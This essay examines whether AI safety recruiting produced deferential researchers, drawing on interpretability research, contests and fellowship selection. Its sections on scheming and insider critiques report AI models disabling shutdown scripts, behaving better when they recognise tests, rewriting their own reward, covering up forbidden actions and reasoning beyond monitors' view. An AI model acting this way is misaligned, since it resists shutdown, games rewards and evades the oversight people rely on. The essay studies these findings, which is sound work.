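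BlueDot Impact already offers courses at two speeds. If it randomly assigned applicants who could manage either speed to one of them, it could find out whether speed alone affects who finishes, who agrees and who can explain why. Its courses are online, so this wouldn't test the effect of living with the organisers for a weekend.

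## What the field's research record shows about conformity and dissent

Nobody has compared recruits from fast and slow routes, but the field's research is public. If recruiting had filled AI safety with deferential people, we would expect them to have concentrated on the research their leaders favoured and seldom criticised those leaders' ideas.

### The rush into interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what an AI model does from its internal parts. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, coined the name in 2020. One well-known result concerns induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern. When the text so far reads ABABA, they locate an earlier A and make the model more likely to predict B, the letter that followed it. Researchers aimed to explain whole models this way, and many people hoped this would reveal whether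 a model was deceiving its users.

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, one of its best-known researchers, for 80,000 Hours. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety as a whole had the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The two figures probably cover different people, since many interpretability researchers work at universities.

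Students concentrated on interpretability more than any other group did. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, reported that 14 of the 16 final projects that June at ARENA, an advanced AI safety course, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons.

Published papers are more varied. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. An automated count based on titles and abstracts classed 2,328 of them as AI safety.

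| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Supervising models that may outperform people | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | 267 | 11% |

Only about 600 of these papers have a confirmed link to an AI safety organisation, training programme or funder, including 16% of the papers from 2026. The table therefore mostly covers work by researchers the field's recruiters may never have met. It also leaves out forum posts and workshop papers, where much of the field's own work appears.

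### Why people chose it

Segerie says he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to use it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". He later taught the subject because students found it engaging, and came to think he had steered too many of them towards it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe newcomers from outside language research, and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many had heard that language models could threaten humanity and that understanding them would reduce the danger. MATS was one of the main programs that brought them into the field. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops.

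Academics had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016, and some complained that newcomers kept rediscovering old results. Popular introductory guides began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's guide credited one widely used technique to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had used it in 2020. A student who relied on such a guide deferred to its author about what was already known. Students in every subject do this, but when most of them start from the same few guides, they all miss the same earlier work.

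Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the field's leaders for the attention given to mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and a co-author argued that attention should follow a method's track record instead of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They considered interpretability's track record poor. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In another study, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of texts.

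Hendrycks works on a rival approach, so he has a stake in this comparison. The article suggests a second cause, that mathematically minded people like the idea of a complete account of how a model works. Choosing a subject because it suits one's taste isn't deference.

Saphra and Wiegreffe put more weight on ordinary incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." EA charities had given millions of dollars in interpretability grants, and established academics began to call their own work mechanistic too. These academics had their own views on the subject, and some had publicly criticised the newcomers. They had not been recruited at retreats, but they still moved towards the funding and the students.

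Mentors can have the same effect. Suppose a programme has 20 mentors with five places each, and 12 of them work on interpretability. Sixty of its 100 fellows will then work on interpretability, whether they are all like Alice or all like Bob. Researchers also follow success, as happens in any science when something appears to work. After Anthropic published promising results in 2023 with a technique called sparse autoencoders, many similar papers soon followed.

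Crowding into a fashionable subject is very weak evidence of whether researchers are deferential. Suppose a field of deferential people would crowd into the subject 90% of the time, and a field of independent people with the same mentors, funders and results would do so 80% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of field equally likely should, after seeing the crowding, put the chance that the field is deferential at only 53%. How researchers respond when evidence turns against the subject is more informative.

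### DeepMind changes direction

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped each item would match a concept people could recognise.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They built detectors for prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful, then tried them on unfamiliar datasets and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. A linear probe, a very simple detector, was almost perfect. Detectors that used around 20 features from a sparse autoencoder worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on new ones, where the team had expected them to do better than the probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about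 half the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

Nine months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the same team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity using few active features, but they had never known how much a given score mattered. They now want projects to be tested on tasks that have objective results and relate to problems that matter for advanced AI. They also noticed that interpretability researchers, themselves included, were biased towards fancy techniques when simple ones would do.

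Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. One of the two teams may have influenced the other, but their published reasons differ. DeepMind's team emphasises that it had been fooling itself about progress, while Lindsey emphasises that current models misbehave in ways that need explaining now.

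A cascade should break when good public evidence arrives, and enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders weakened within about 18 months of the result that started it. Some of the best evidence against the technique came from people who had spent a year working on it. Deferential people could have taken up the subject because others had, but people who were only deferring probably wouldn't have designed a fair test of the technique and published the result.

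Replying to Nanda and colleagues, Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable and urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", giving Olah as an example. Segerie had also doubted Anthropic's plan before its 2023 results came out. Nanda and colleagues thanked several people who had made the same points earlier, but doubted they could have reached their conclusion with any confidence without running the tests. A field can reasonably try a promising method for two years and then drop it, but having so many people try it at once is harder to defend.

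Richard Ngo, who had earlier warned that long-standing EA members could share errors without noticing, had a different objection. He thought that asking how each project will pay off steers people away from important science, since Newton couldn't have predicted what his mechanics would lead to. He said that much of his generation of AI safety researchers no longer even aimed to solve alignment, and that EA's growing influence might be part of the reason. One commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. If Ngo is right, recruits have absorbed a shared way of choosing problems, which can lead them to the same conclusions even when each of them thinks independently.

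### Talking apes and scheming models

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs within a few years, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar results, and by 1978 many expected to be able to talk to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped so too, but when he recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was an ungrammatical string of requests for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

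*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want it to have, is repeating these mistakes. The 12 researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. They argue that many claims rest on anecdotes, studies often lack proper comparisons, nobody has settled what would count as scheming, and researchers describe models as if they had human intentions.

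In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, although they had only shown that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers tell a model to pursue one goal at all costs and then give it a conflicting instruction, such as to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but that wouldn't make it a threat to humanity.

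They link these weaknesses to the people involved. Most of the papers, they write, come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community that expects human-level AI soon, so there is "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". They document the shared outlook but not its effect on the research. Haste or the newness of the subject could also explain the lack of proper comparisons, and they don't compare scheming research with other new areas of machine learning. They also praise the field for releasing its data and code, and note that some of the papers they criticise include caveats about their limits.

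Transformer describes habits that make mistakes of this kind harder to catch. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing in academic venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months. Work on the Alignment Forum gets quick and detailed comments, but people become members by earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

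Later research supports Summerfield and colleagues on one important case. While solving maths problems, several models had disabled a script that would shut them down, sometimes after researchers had asked them to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied. But this correction came from inside the tight-knit community, which counts against the charge of groupthink.

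Another later result favours the researchers who study scheming. Earlier work had found that models can pick out safety tests from a set of transcripts, and some researchers concluded that models know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues objected that a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern linked to recognising a test. This suggests that the model used its recognition of tests to decide how to behave, though suppressing the pattern might also have disturbed something else.

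Events outside the laboratory have since weakened the complaint that the stories were contrived. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. It may still be wrong to say these systems have human intentions, but such incidents are clearly not trivial.

### What the founder left behind

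A field can also inherit opinions from its founders. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk since the field's early days, thinks several of Eliezer Yudkowsky's views have done lasting harm. One was that the main plan should be to build a friendly AI before anyone else builds an unfriendly one. Another was that alignment researchers could solve the necessary philosophical problems themselves, without much help from academic philosophers. Dai compares companies that build advanced AI without philosophers on staff to a company building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

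Yudkowsky also treated decision theory, the study of rational choice, as central to AI safety. Dai considers this a historical accident, because people elsewhere seem to take little interest in the connection, including at AI companies where Yudkowsky has less influence. Another researcher disagreed, saying that similar ideas would have become popular once people started thinking about digital minds, and that safety staff at the companies do discuss them.

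Dai argued against the race to build friendly AI from the beginning, but now thinks he may not have argued hard enough against Yudkowsky's views, because he benefited from them. He already had ideas about decision theory, and Yudkowsky's interest made them important. Dai formed his own opinions rather than taking Yudkowsky's on trust, but the community rewarded him for some of them, which gave him less reason to press the others.

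Founder effects don't require intense recruiting, because the first people in a field shape it however they arrived. These effects don't always last. Yudkowsky himself now campaigns against racing. The conference count included only 27 papers on agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to his early programme. That is about 1% of the total, though these researchers often publish elsewhere. The many newcomers who chose interpretability passed over the founder's favourite subject. They may have been thinking for themselves or following newer leaders.

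### Insiders who attacked the case for danger

Alex Turner, who complained of hero worship in the field, has criticised one of its basic assumptions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a system a reward. Many people assumed that a system trained this way would come to seek reward for its own sake, and might take control from humans to secure it. In 2022 Turner argued that this doesn't follow, because reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. A child praised for tidying her room may grow up to care about tidiness rather than praise.

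Others replied that a capable enough system could work out what earns reward and start to pursue it. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a model trained on tasks it could cheat at occasionally rewrote its own reward. Turner's argument is still a reason not to assume such behaviour is inevitable, but it can't show how common it will be.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a different argument for expecting scheming, based on counting possible goals. According to this argument, a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well in training, so that people will deploy it and it can pursue the goal later. Since far more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well sincerely, the conclusion is that a trained model will probably scheme.

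Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network is trained on the correct answers to 10 of 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other 10, and only one is entirely correct. If all were equally likely, the network would have almost no chance of getting every answer right, but real networks often do well on questions they haven't seen. Training favours some answers over others, so the number of possibilities alone doesn't predict how a network will answer.

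Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued for counting the ways a network could be built, which would give more weight to simple rules and so explain why networks learn. That leaves open whether training favours schemers or sincere models, which experiments can address better than counting can. It is hard to tell how much Belrose and Pope influenced the experiments that followed, because other researchers already had reasons to run them.

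Segerie attacked interpretability, which many people hoped would guard against deceptive models. He argued that almost anything it could do for safety would be easier to do without it. If DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he wrote, the discovery would probably have come from ordinary prompting. Nanda and colleagues' study of shutdown fits that expectation, since they needed only prompts and the model's written reasoning. Segerie also expected that reading a model's reasoning would be an easier way to monitor it than interpretability, but according to Lindsey, this is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

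None of these critics seems to have been driven out of the field. Belrose led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and Turner later worked at Google DeepMind. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues as one of the sources of steering vectors, the technique Anthropic used to suppress Claude's recognition of tests. Segerie's main target was Nanda's list of reasons for studying interpretability, and Nanda gave him feedback on the draft.

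Segerie is one example of a quick recruit who did not stay deferential. By his own account, he entered interpretability with few questions and steered students towards it, but he later wrote a long attack on it. An organiser who judged his independence on his first day would probably have got it wrong. But he is only one person, and people who never questioned their choice of subject have little reason to write about it.

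### The price of disagreeing

Unlike those critics, who signed their names, about ten EA members published a critique of the movement anonymously in January 2023 because they feared for their careers, their access to EA events and their chances of funding. Most of them worked on existential risk, and their critique ran to more than 20,000 words. Each had reached most of the criticisms alone, then discovered in private conversations that many others agreed or were easy to persuade.

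Other critics shared Carla Zoe Cremer's view that the movement welcomed small corrections but not challenges to its basic methods or prominent figures. Some critics had learned to feign deference and phrase their objections as innocent questions. Anyone who measured deference by how people talked would therefore mistake some dissenters for the most deferential people.

Critics' best example comes from 2022, when the effective altruism (EA) movement held a contest for criticism of itself. One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, warned about the movement's dependence on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The entry won nothing. Another person posted a comment giving reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, but it received many downvotes and its author eventually deleted it. FTX collapsed that November.

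The critique has stronger evidence that people fear being punished for dissent than that anyone punishes them. It mentions people whose superiors had softly censored them, but its case that critics risk losing funding rests mainly on who receives grants and how closely funders and researchers are connected. Funders had said publicly that they valued a range of views. But fear can silence people even if no funder ever retaliates. For example, a researcher who sees a 5% chance that a critical post would cost her a $100,000 grant faces an expected loss of $5,000 from posting it, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

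That fear is easier to understand in a field with one dominant donor. Among the safety papers in the conference count, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and only ten credit the next-largest charitable funder. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has spent over $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. It also describes the donor's influence as a problem, while disclosing that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. This is some evidence that critics don't automatically lose their funding, though a news outlet may have more protection than a junior researcher.

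AI companies can suppress findings for commercial reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. Someone who reads only the published work could mistake that caution for agreement.

The critics who signed their names may therefore be the ones who could do so at little risk. Turner, Belrose and Hendrycks had technical skills that employers outside the movement would pay for, and they mostly disputed claims about AI, which a critic can support with experiments. A student organiser who doubts the movement's priorities has neither advantage. The public record probably gives a fair picture of technical disagreement in AI safety but understates disagreement about who should run the field and what it should fund.

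### What a newcomer can now check

At a workshop in 2019, Arthur Milchior heard claims about AI progress that he couldn't assess. A newcomer in 2026 can check more for herself. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions Claude took during tests and internal use.

Ines can also run some experiments. She would need access to a model, a short script and two versions of the instructions to repeat DeepMind's study of shutdown. She could see whether the model disables the script, then whether a clearer instruction stops it from doing so. After an afternoon of this, she would have examined one piece of the evidence herself and might notice when somebody exaggerates it, though she wouldn't be an expert.

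She still can't check much of the case. No incident so far shows how likely a future system is to seize power, and only argument connects covering up a forbidden action to taking over a country. The companies also investigate their own models and decide which incidents to publish. Her position may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Company researchers can respond by looking inside the model, which outsiders usually can't do.

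Even so, the new evidence makes quick agreement a weaker sign of deference than it used to be. Someone who accepts the danger of AI over a weekend in 2026 may have read the incident reports before arriving, while in 2016 they would have had little to go on except arguments and other people's confidence.

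## Attempts to attract and keep independent thinkers

### Changes to discussion groups

Ines can test a few claims about current AI models herself. For the rest of the case, she depends on how her discussion group handles arguments. Organisers have proposed doing the reading during the session, having a participant start by summarising the argument, asking everyone for the strongest objection, and no longer treating the conversation as an attempt to persuade.

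The guide that pooled advice from 13 AI safety groups already recommends the first of these. Asking for a summary goes further, because someone who has read a text without understanding it will notice when she tries to explain it. Asking participants why they put AI safety first works similarly. If Dave Banerjee had asked his fellows at Columbia for their reasons as well as their choices, he would have had some idea whether they were deferring.

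No organiser seems to have compared groups that use these methods with groups that don't. The closest thing to a test is the 2019 workshop where the speaker asked for criticism, but Arthur Milchior kept his main objection to himself because he wanted a job. An invitation to disagree is probably less effective when it comes from someone who hands out jobs or places at retreats.

A facilitator could make it easier to disagree by collecting anonymous written objections or by asking one participant to argue the other side. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a single ally helped students resist a wrong majority, but the students thought the ally was sincere, whereas a discussion group would know that its critic was playing a part.

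It is harder to stop trying to persuade people, because an organiser who stops may recruit fewer of them, and a funder who counts career changes will notice only the drop. There are also arguments against trying. Newcomers can do useful work without having worked out for themselves why AI is dangerous, and a student who hears every objection in her first month may end up confused and do nothing.

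### Saying whose opinion it is

After surveying whom people followed on AI timelines, Sam Clarke suspected that nearly everything people knew about timelines came from about ten people, but that everyone treated everyone else's dates as separate evidence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) therefore asked people to say where their dates came from. For example, someone might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model and got 2030 but hasn't checked the model's assumptions, or that she has no view and doesn't know whom to follow.

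One commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, had seen the problem in 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would soon reach a certain milestone because they had heard it from clever people they trusted. Gaensbauer asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other clever people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Deferring to Hassabis worked, since AI reached the milestone about a year later, but anyone who treated the claims as a dozen separate forecasts would have been far too confident.

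The norm takes almost no effort, but people can follow it only if they know where their views came from. Emrik pointed out that someone who hears a technical argument may think it persuaded her when she just trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this often.

Naming an expert also doesn't show how the expert came to hold the view. In a survey that Emrik cites, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents, probably because believers are more likely to take up the subject. The same selection affects experts on the dangers of AI. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described a habit that the norm wouldn't expose. If a critic whom the community dislikes says advanced AI is far away, people may respond by expecting it sooner.

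### The 2022 criticism contest

Several organisations have tried paying people to disagree. EA's 2022 contest asked for criticism and "red teaming", which means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* promised $100,000 in prizes. The judges received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them.

Alex Bates, a self-described relative outsider, won the largest award, $25,000, for two posts that rebuilt and criticised GiveWell's model of how much good charities do. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for challenging the assumptions behind Cotra's model of AI timelines, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for a new approach to population ethics. Judges also awarded $5,000 each to critiques of powerful organisations, including one of CEA and one of Open Philanthropy's $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform.

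The clearest change of mind followed an entry that won only $1,000. It argued that GiveWell's analysis of deworming programmes gave too little weight to how the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that a correction would lower its estimate, and said that making it earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. The prize was well worth the money, but few claims about the danger from AI are as easy to correct as a global health estimate that a critic can recalculate in a spreadsheet.

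The contest drew criticism of recruiting and of the movement's main donor, but some of the entries most relevant to this question won no prize. One judge's list of near misses included Theo Hawking's account of Alice and Bob, which one reader said in reply had changed their mind more than any other post on community building. The same judge hesitated before listing the pseudonymous warning about EA's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried.

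One judge speculated that entries attacking EA's foundations tended to make the vaguest recommendations. If so, judges who like practical advice will unintentionally favour small corrections, although Gloor's prize shows that they made exceptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which praised the organisers for paying for public criticism but asked what kinds of criticism their announcement implied would go unrewarded. It won $1,000, even though many judges disagreed with it. Another judge, who described their politics as leftist, regretted the lack of well-informed criticism from the left and liked the idea of a second panel of EA's opponents.

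### Paying people to challenge a funder

Open Philanthropy ran a contest closer to AI safety. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that would influence the funder's views on the probability that anyone would develop AI by 2043 that could do nearly all valuable work, and on the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of such AI if it arrived by 2070. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries and six winners.

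| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | A trained AI has less than a 1% chance of being deceptively aligned by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can give a starting estimate of the risk |
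| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should take more account of uncertainty about each step |

The funder gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. The funder had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work. AI safety's largest donor was therefore willing to pay people who thought its fears were exaggerated. This is decent evidence that dissent doesn't always cost people money, at least when it is technical and well argued.

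There is much less evidence that the essays changed anyone's mind. Schukraft told a reader that the essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a contest for challenges would naturally reward people less worried than the funder. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate, and how, but got no answer in the discussion. Both contest questions asked for a probability, so the judges could have shown whether the contest worked by publishing their own estimates from before and after reading the essays.

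Mowshowitz expected the opportunity to be wasted because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments had convinced the judges. A prize for independent thinking can also lead people to defer to whoever awards it. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought some of the winning essays were weak and worried that people would trust them because a prestigious funder had chosen them.

### What a critic can expect to earn

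Harri Besceli, the former CEA grantmaker, thinks criticism contests are good but sees them, along with CEA's efforts to admit people with varied views to conferences, as "patches on a system whose structural dynamics push the other way". Jobs and grants affect people all year, whereas a contest lasts a few months.

The prize amounts partly support this. The 2022 contest paid about $350 per entry on average, and the AI contest about $1,670. A researcher whose expected loss from publishing criticism is $5,000, as in the earlier example, would break even in the AI contest only if she were about three times as likely to win as the average entrant. Someone like Bates, whose living presumably doesn't depend on EA grants, can enter without risking that loss. Prizes therefore attract criticism mainly from people with little to lose, which is useful but doesn't help insiders who keep quiet.

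Besceli also warns that it is hard to tell whether someone understands EA's principles or has just read the right books and learned the vocabulary. Any programme that tries to select for independence faces the same problem, because applicants soon learn what an independent thinker is supposed to sound like.

### Programmes meant to produce new agendas

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, started a programme called Refine to find resourceful people with unusual minds and help them build radically different research agendas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed many more approaches to conceptual alignment (working out what the problem is and what would solve it), but that mentors mostly taught the few that existed.

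Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the programme's five participants produced a research agenda very different from established ones. Two pursued their own ideas, which were fairly close to existing work, and one was still developing an agenda. Another found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. The group published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. But Conjecture scored the programme zero out of five on its main goal and planned no second round.

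Conjecture partly blamed its decision to advertise on EA and rationalist websites and chat servers, which made a linguist or sociologist unlikely to apply. It also thought it should have selected more strongly for people who could generate ideas, admit mistakes and cope with working alone, and should have started by having participants criticize existing models of alignment.

Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If each had a 10% chance of founding a new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. Conjecture also judged the programme only a few weeks after it ended, and a new agenda can take years to develop.

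PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits from other disciplines. Its first fellowship, in 2022, paired 20 physicists, philosophers, neuroscientists, biologists and others with experienced alignment researchers for 12 weeks. The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress, and believed the programme had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. These people hadn't spent years absorbing the field's opinions, and they brought their own methods.

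But outsiders have their own reasons to conform. PIBBSS's organisers suspected that academic careers pushed fellows towards writing papers when a quick forum post would have let others criticise their ideas sooner. A biologist with a university job can risk annoying an AI safety funder, but she still needs other biologists' approval. The programme also attracted few legal and political theorists, so it didn't fully solve Refine's recruiting problem.

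Some of PIBBSS's results look like the new approaches Refine wanted. PIBBSS lists a 2024 paper by Shai and colleagues that used computational mechanics, a theory from outside AI, to study what language models represent internally. Another fellow, Weil, worked on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. But by 2024 more projects dealt with present-day AI systems, and one mentor praised a fellow's interpretability work by the standards of an existing agenda, calling it "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". PIBBSS planned to restore a better balance of research directions the next year.

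Fellows still questioned popular subjects when they worked on them. In 2024, when many interpretability researchers were still enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, the biomedical researcher Matthew Clarke found that the features in them tend to appear together in patterns, which challenged an assumption that the features were independent. PIBBSS continues to recruit widely. Its first winter fellowship, which runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, is open to people from the humanities.

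AFFINE, a month-long retreat in 2026, tried to use immersion to encourage original thought. It brought together 30 people to look for new ways of framing the alignment problem, and the organisers told them that nobody would judge them on what they produced. The participants didn't believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Eventually the organisers told them to work on ambitious theory and avoid anything they could make much progress on in a month. The organisers also had participants teach one another through an app, which reduced their dependence on mentors.

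Participants rated their willingness to recommend AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, but they could have given that score because they had thought hard for a month or because they had absorbed the organisers' views. The organisers believe that the field lacks the right concepts and neglects philosophy. A participant who came to share these beliefs might have reached them independently, or might have done what Banerjee did at his retreat. The organisers say they can't measure how freely people thought, but they could at least have asked everyone to write down their model of the problem on the first day.

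### How MATS looks for judgment

Refine and PIBBSS are small, and larger programmes have more influence over who enters the field. In 2023 MATS acknowledged that fast growth might bring in "naive or overly deferent viewpoints" and called this a real and important concern. It had recently hired staff to help fellows with research strategy, partly to separate support from evaluation, so that fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to a mentor. Milchior would have benefited from such support at his workshop.

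MATS now says its fellows tend to do well if they are comfortable with open-ended problems, can work independently and are willing to abandon their first ideas. It also wants fellows to be strongly motivated to pursue a career in AI safety. These traits can conflict, because someone willing to abandon her first ideas might stop believing that AI safety should come first.

For the summer 2026 cohort, some mentors asked for a test of research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing and how. Applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 people took the test. Mentors shortlisted 47% of those who exceeded expectations and 12% of those who fell below them. The scores had almost no correlation with the formula MATS used to compare applicants' skills, so the test apparently measured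 something else.

It isn't clear that this was independence, since mentors may have preferred applicants who judged the nanobots as they would have themselves. The test is also easy to fake with AI. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score matched the top group's, though mentors shortlisted only three of them. For its next cohort, MATS required empirical applicants to take one or two standardised assessments, covering research taste and technical skill, before they could apply to mentors.

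Another part of the formula works against applicants with unusual backgrounds. Research skills made up half of an empirical applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if her experience was distant from the projects she had applied for. A physicist with otherwise full marks would therefore have scored 80% instead of 100%. This is sensible for a mentor who needs help with an existing project, but people likely to start a new agenda often have experience that is distant from existing ones. The multiplier also makes it harder for people overlooked by traditional pipelines to get in, though MATS says that it welcomes them.

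Once fellows arrive, their mentors rate them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all application features together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Reviewers' scores for research independence appeared to help predict the ratings in both cohorts that had them. But each analysis covered fewer than 70 fellows, and MATS concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

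The ratings average scores for four qualities: knowledge of the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". It is reasonable to ask fellows for mission alignment if that means wanting to prevent a catastrophe. But if mentors take it to mean agreeing about which catastrophe is likely, a quarter of the rating rewards agreement, and a programme that got better at predicting ratings would select for agreement more efficiently.

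Kairos and Constellation, a shared AI safety workspace in Berkeley, describe the usual route into research as a BlueDot Impact course, then ARENA, SPAR and MATS. Over a five-week course, a BlueDot facilitator can see how someone responds to objections, which an application form can't show. If facilitators kept a short record of how people argued, not what they concluded, it could be more useful to MATS than another test.

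### What slower recruiting would cost

Most of these remedies take extra time, and the invented campus of 1,000 students illustrates when that time is worthwhile. A weekend's outreach to all of them recruited 30 checkers and 280 quick adopters. If three months of contact costs three times as much per student, the same budget reaches 333 students, of whom 60 checkers and 93 adopters eventually agree. Compared with the weekend outreach, the organiser gains 30 checkers and loses 187 adopters, so the slow route is better only if a checker is worth more than about six adopters (187 / 30 = 6.2).

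If the slow route costs *k* times as much per student, that threshold is

280 × (*k* − 1) / (180 − 30*k*).

| Cost per student, compared with a weekend | Checkers | Adopters | Slow route is better if a checker is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 | 187 | 1 adopter |
| 2 times | 90 | 140 | 2.3 adopters |
| 3 times | 60 | 93 | 6.2 adopters |
| 4 times | 45 | 70 | 14 adopters |
| 5 times | 36 | 56 | 37 adopters |
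| 6 times | 30 | 47 | It is never better |

When the slow route costs six times as much as the weekend, it yields no more checkers and far fewer adopters. This result depends so much on cost that an organiser would need to know her own costs before choosing between them.

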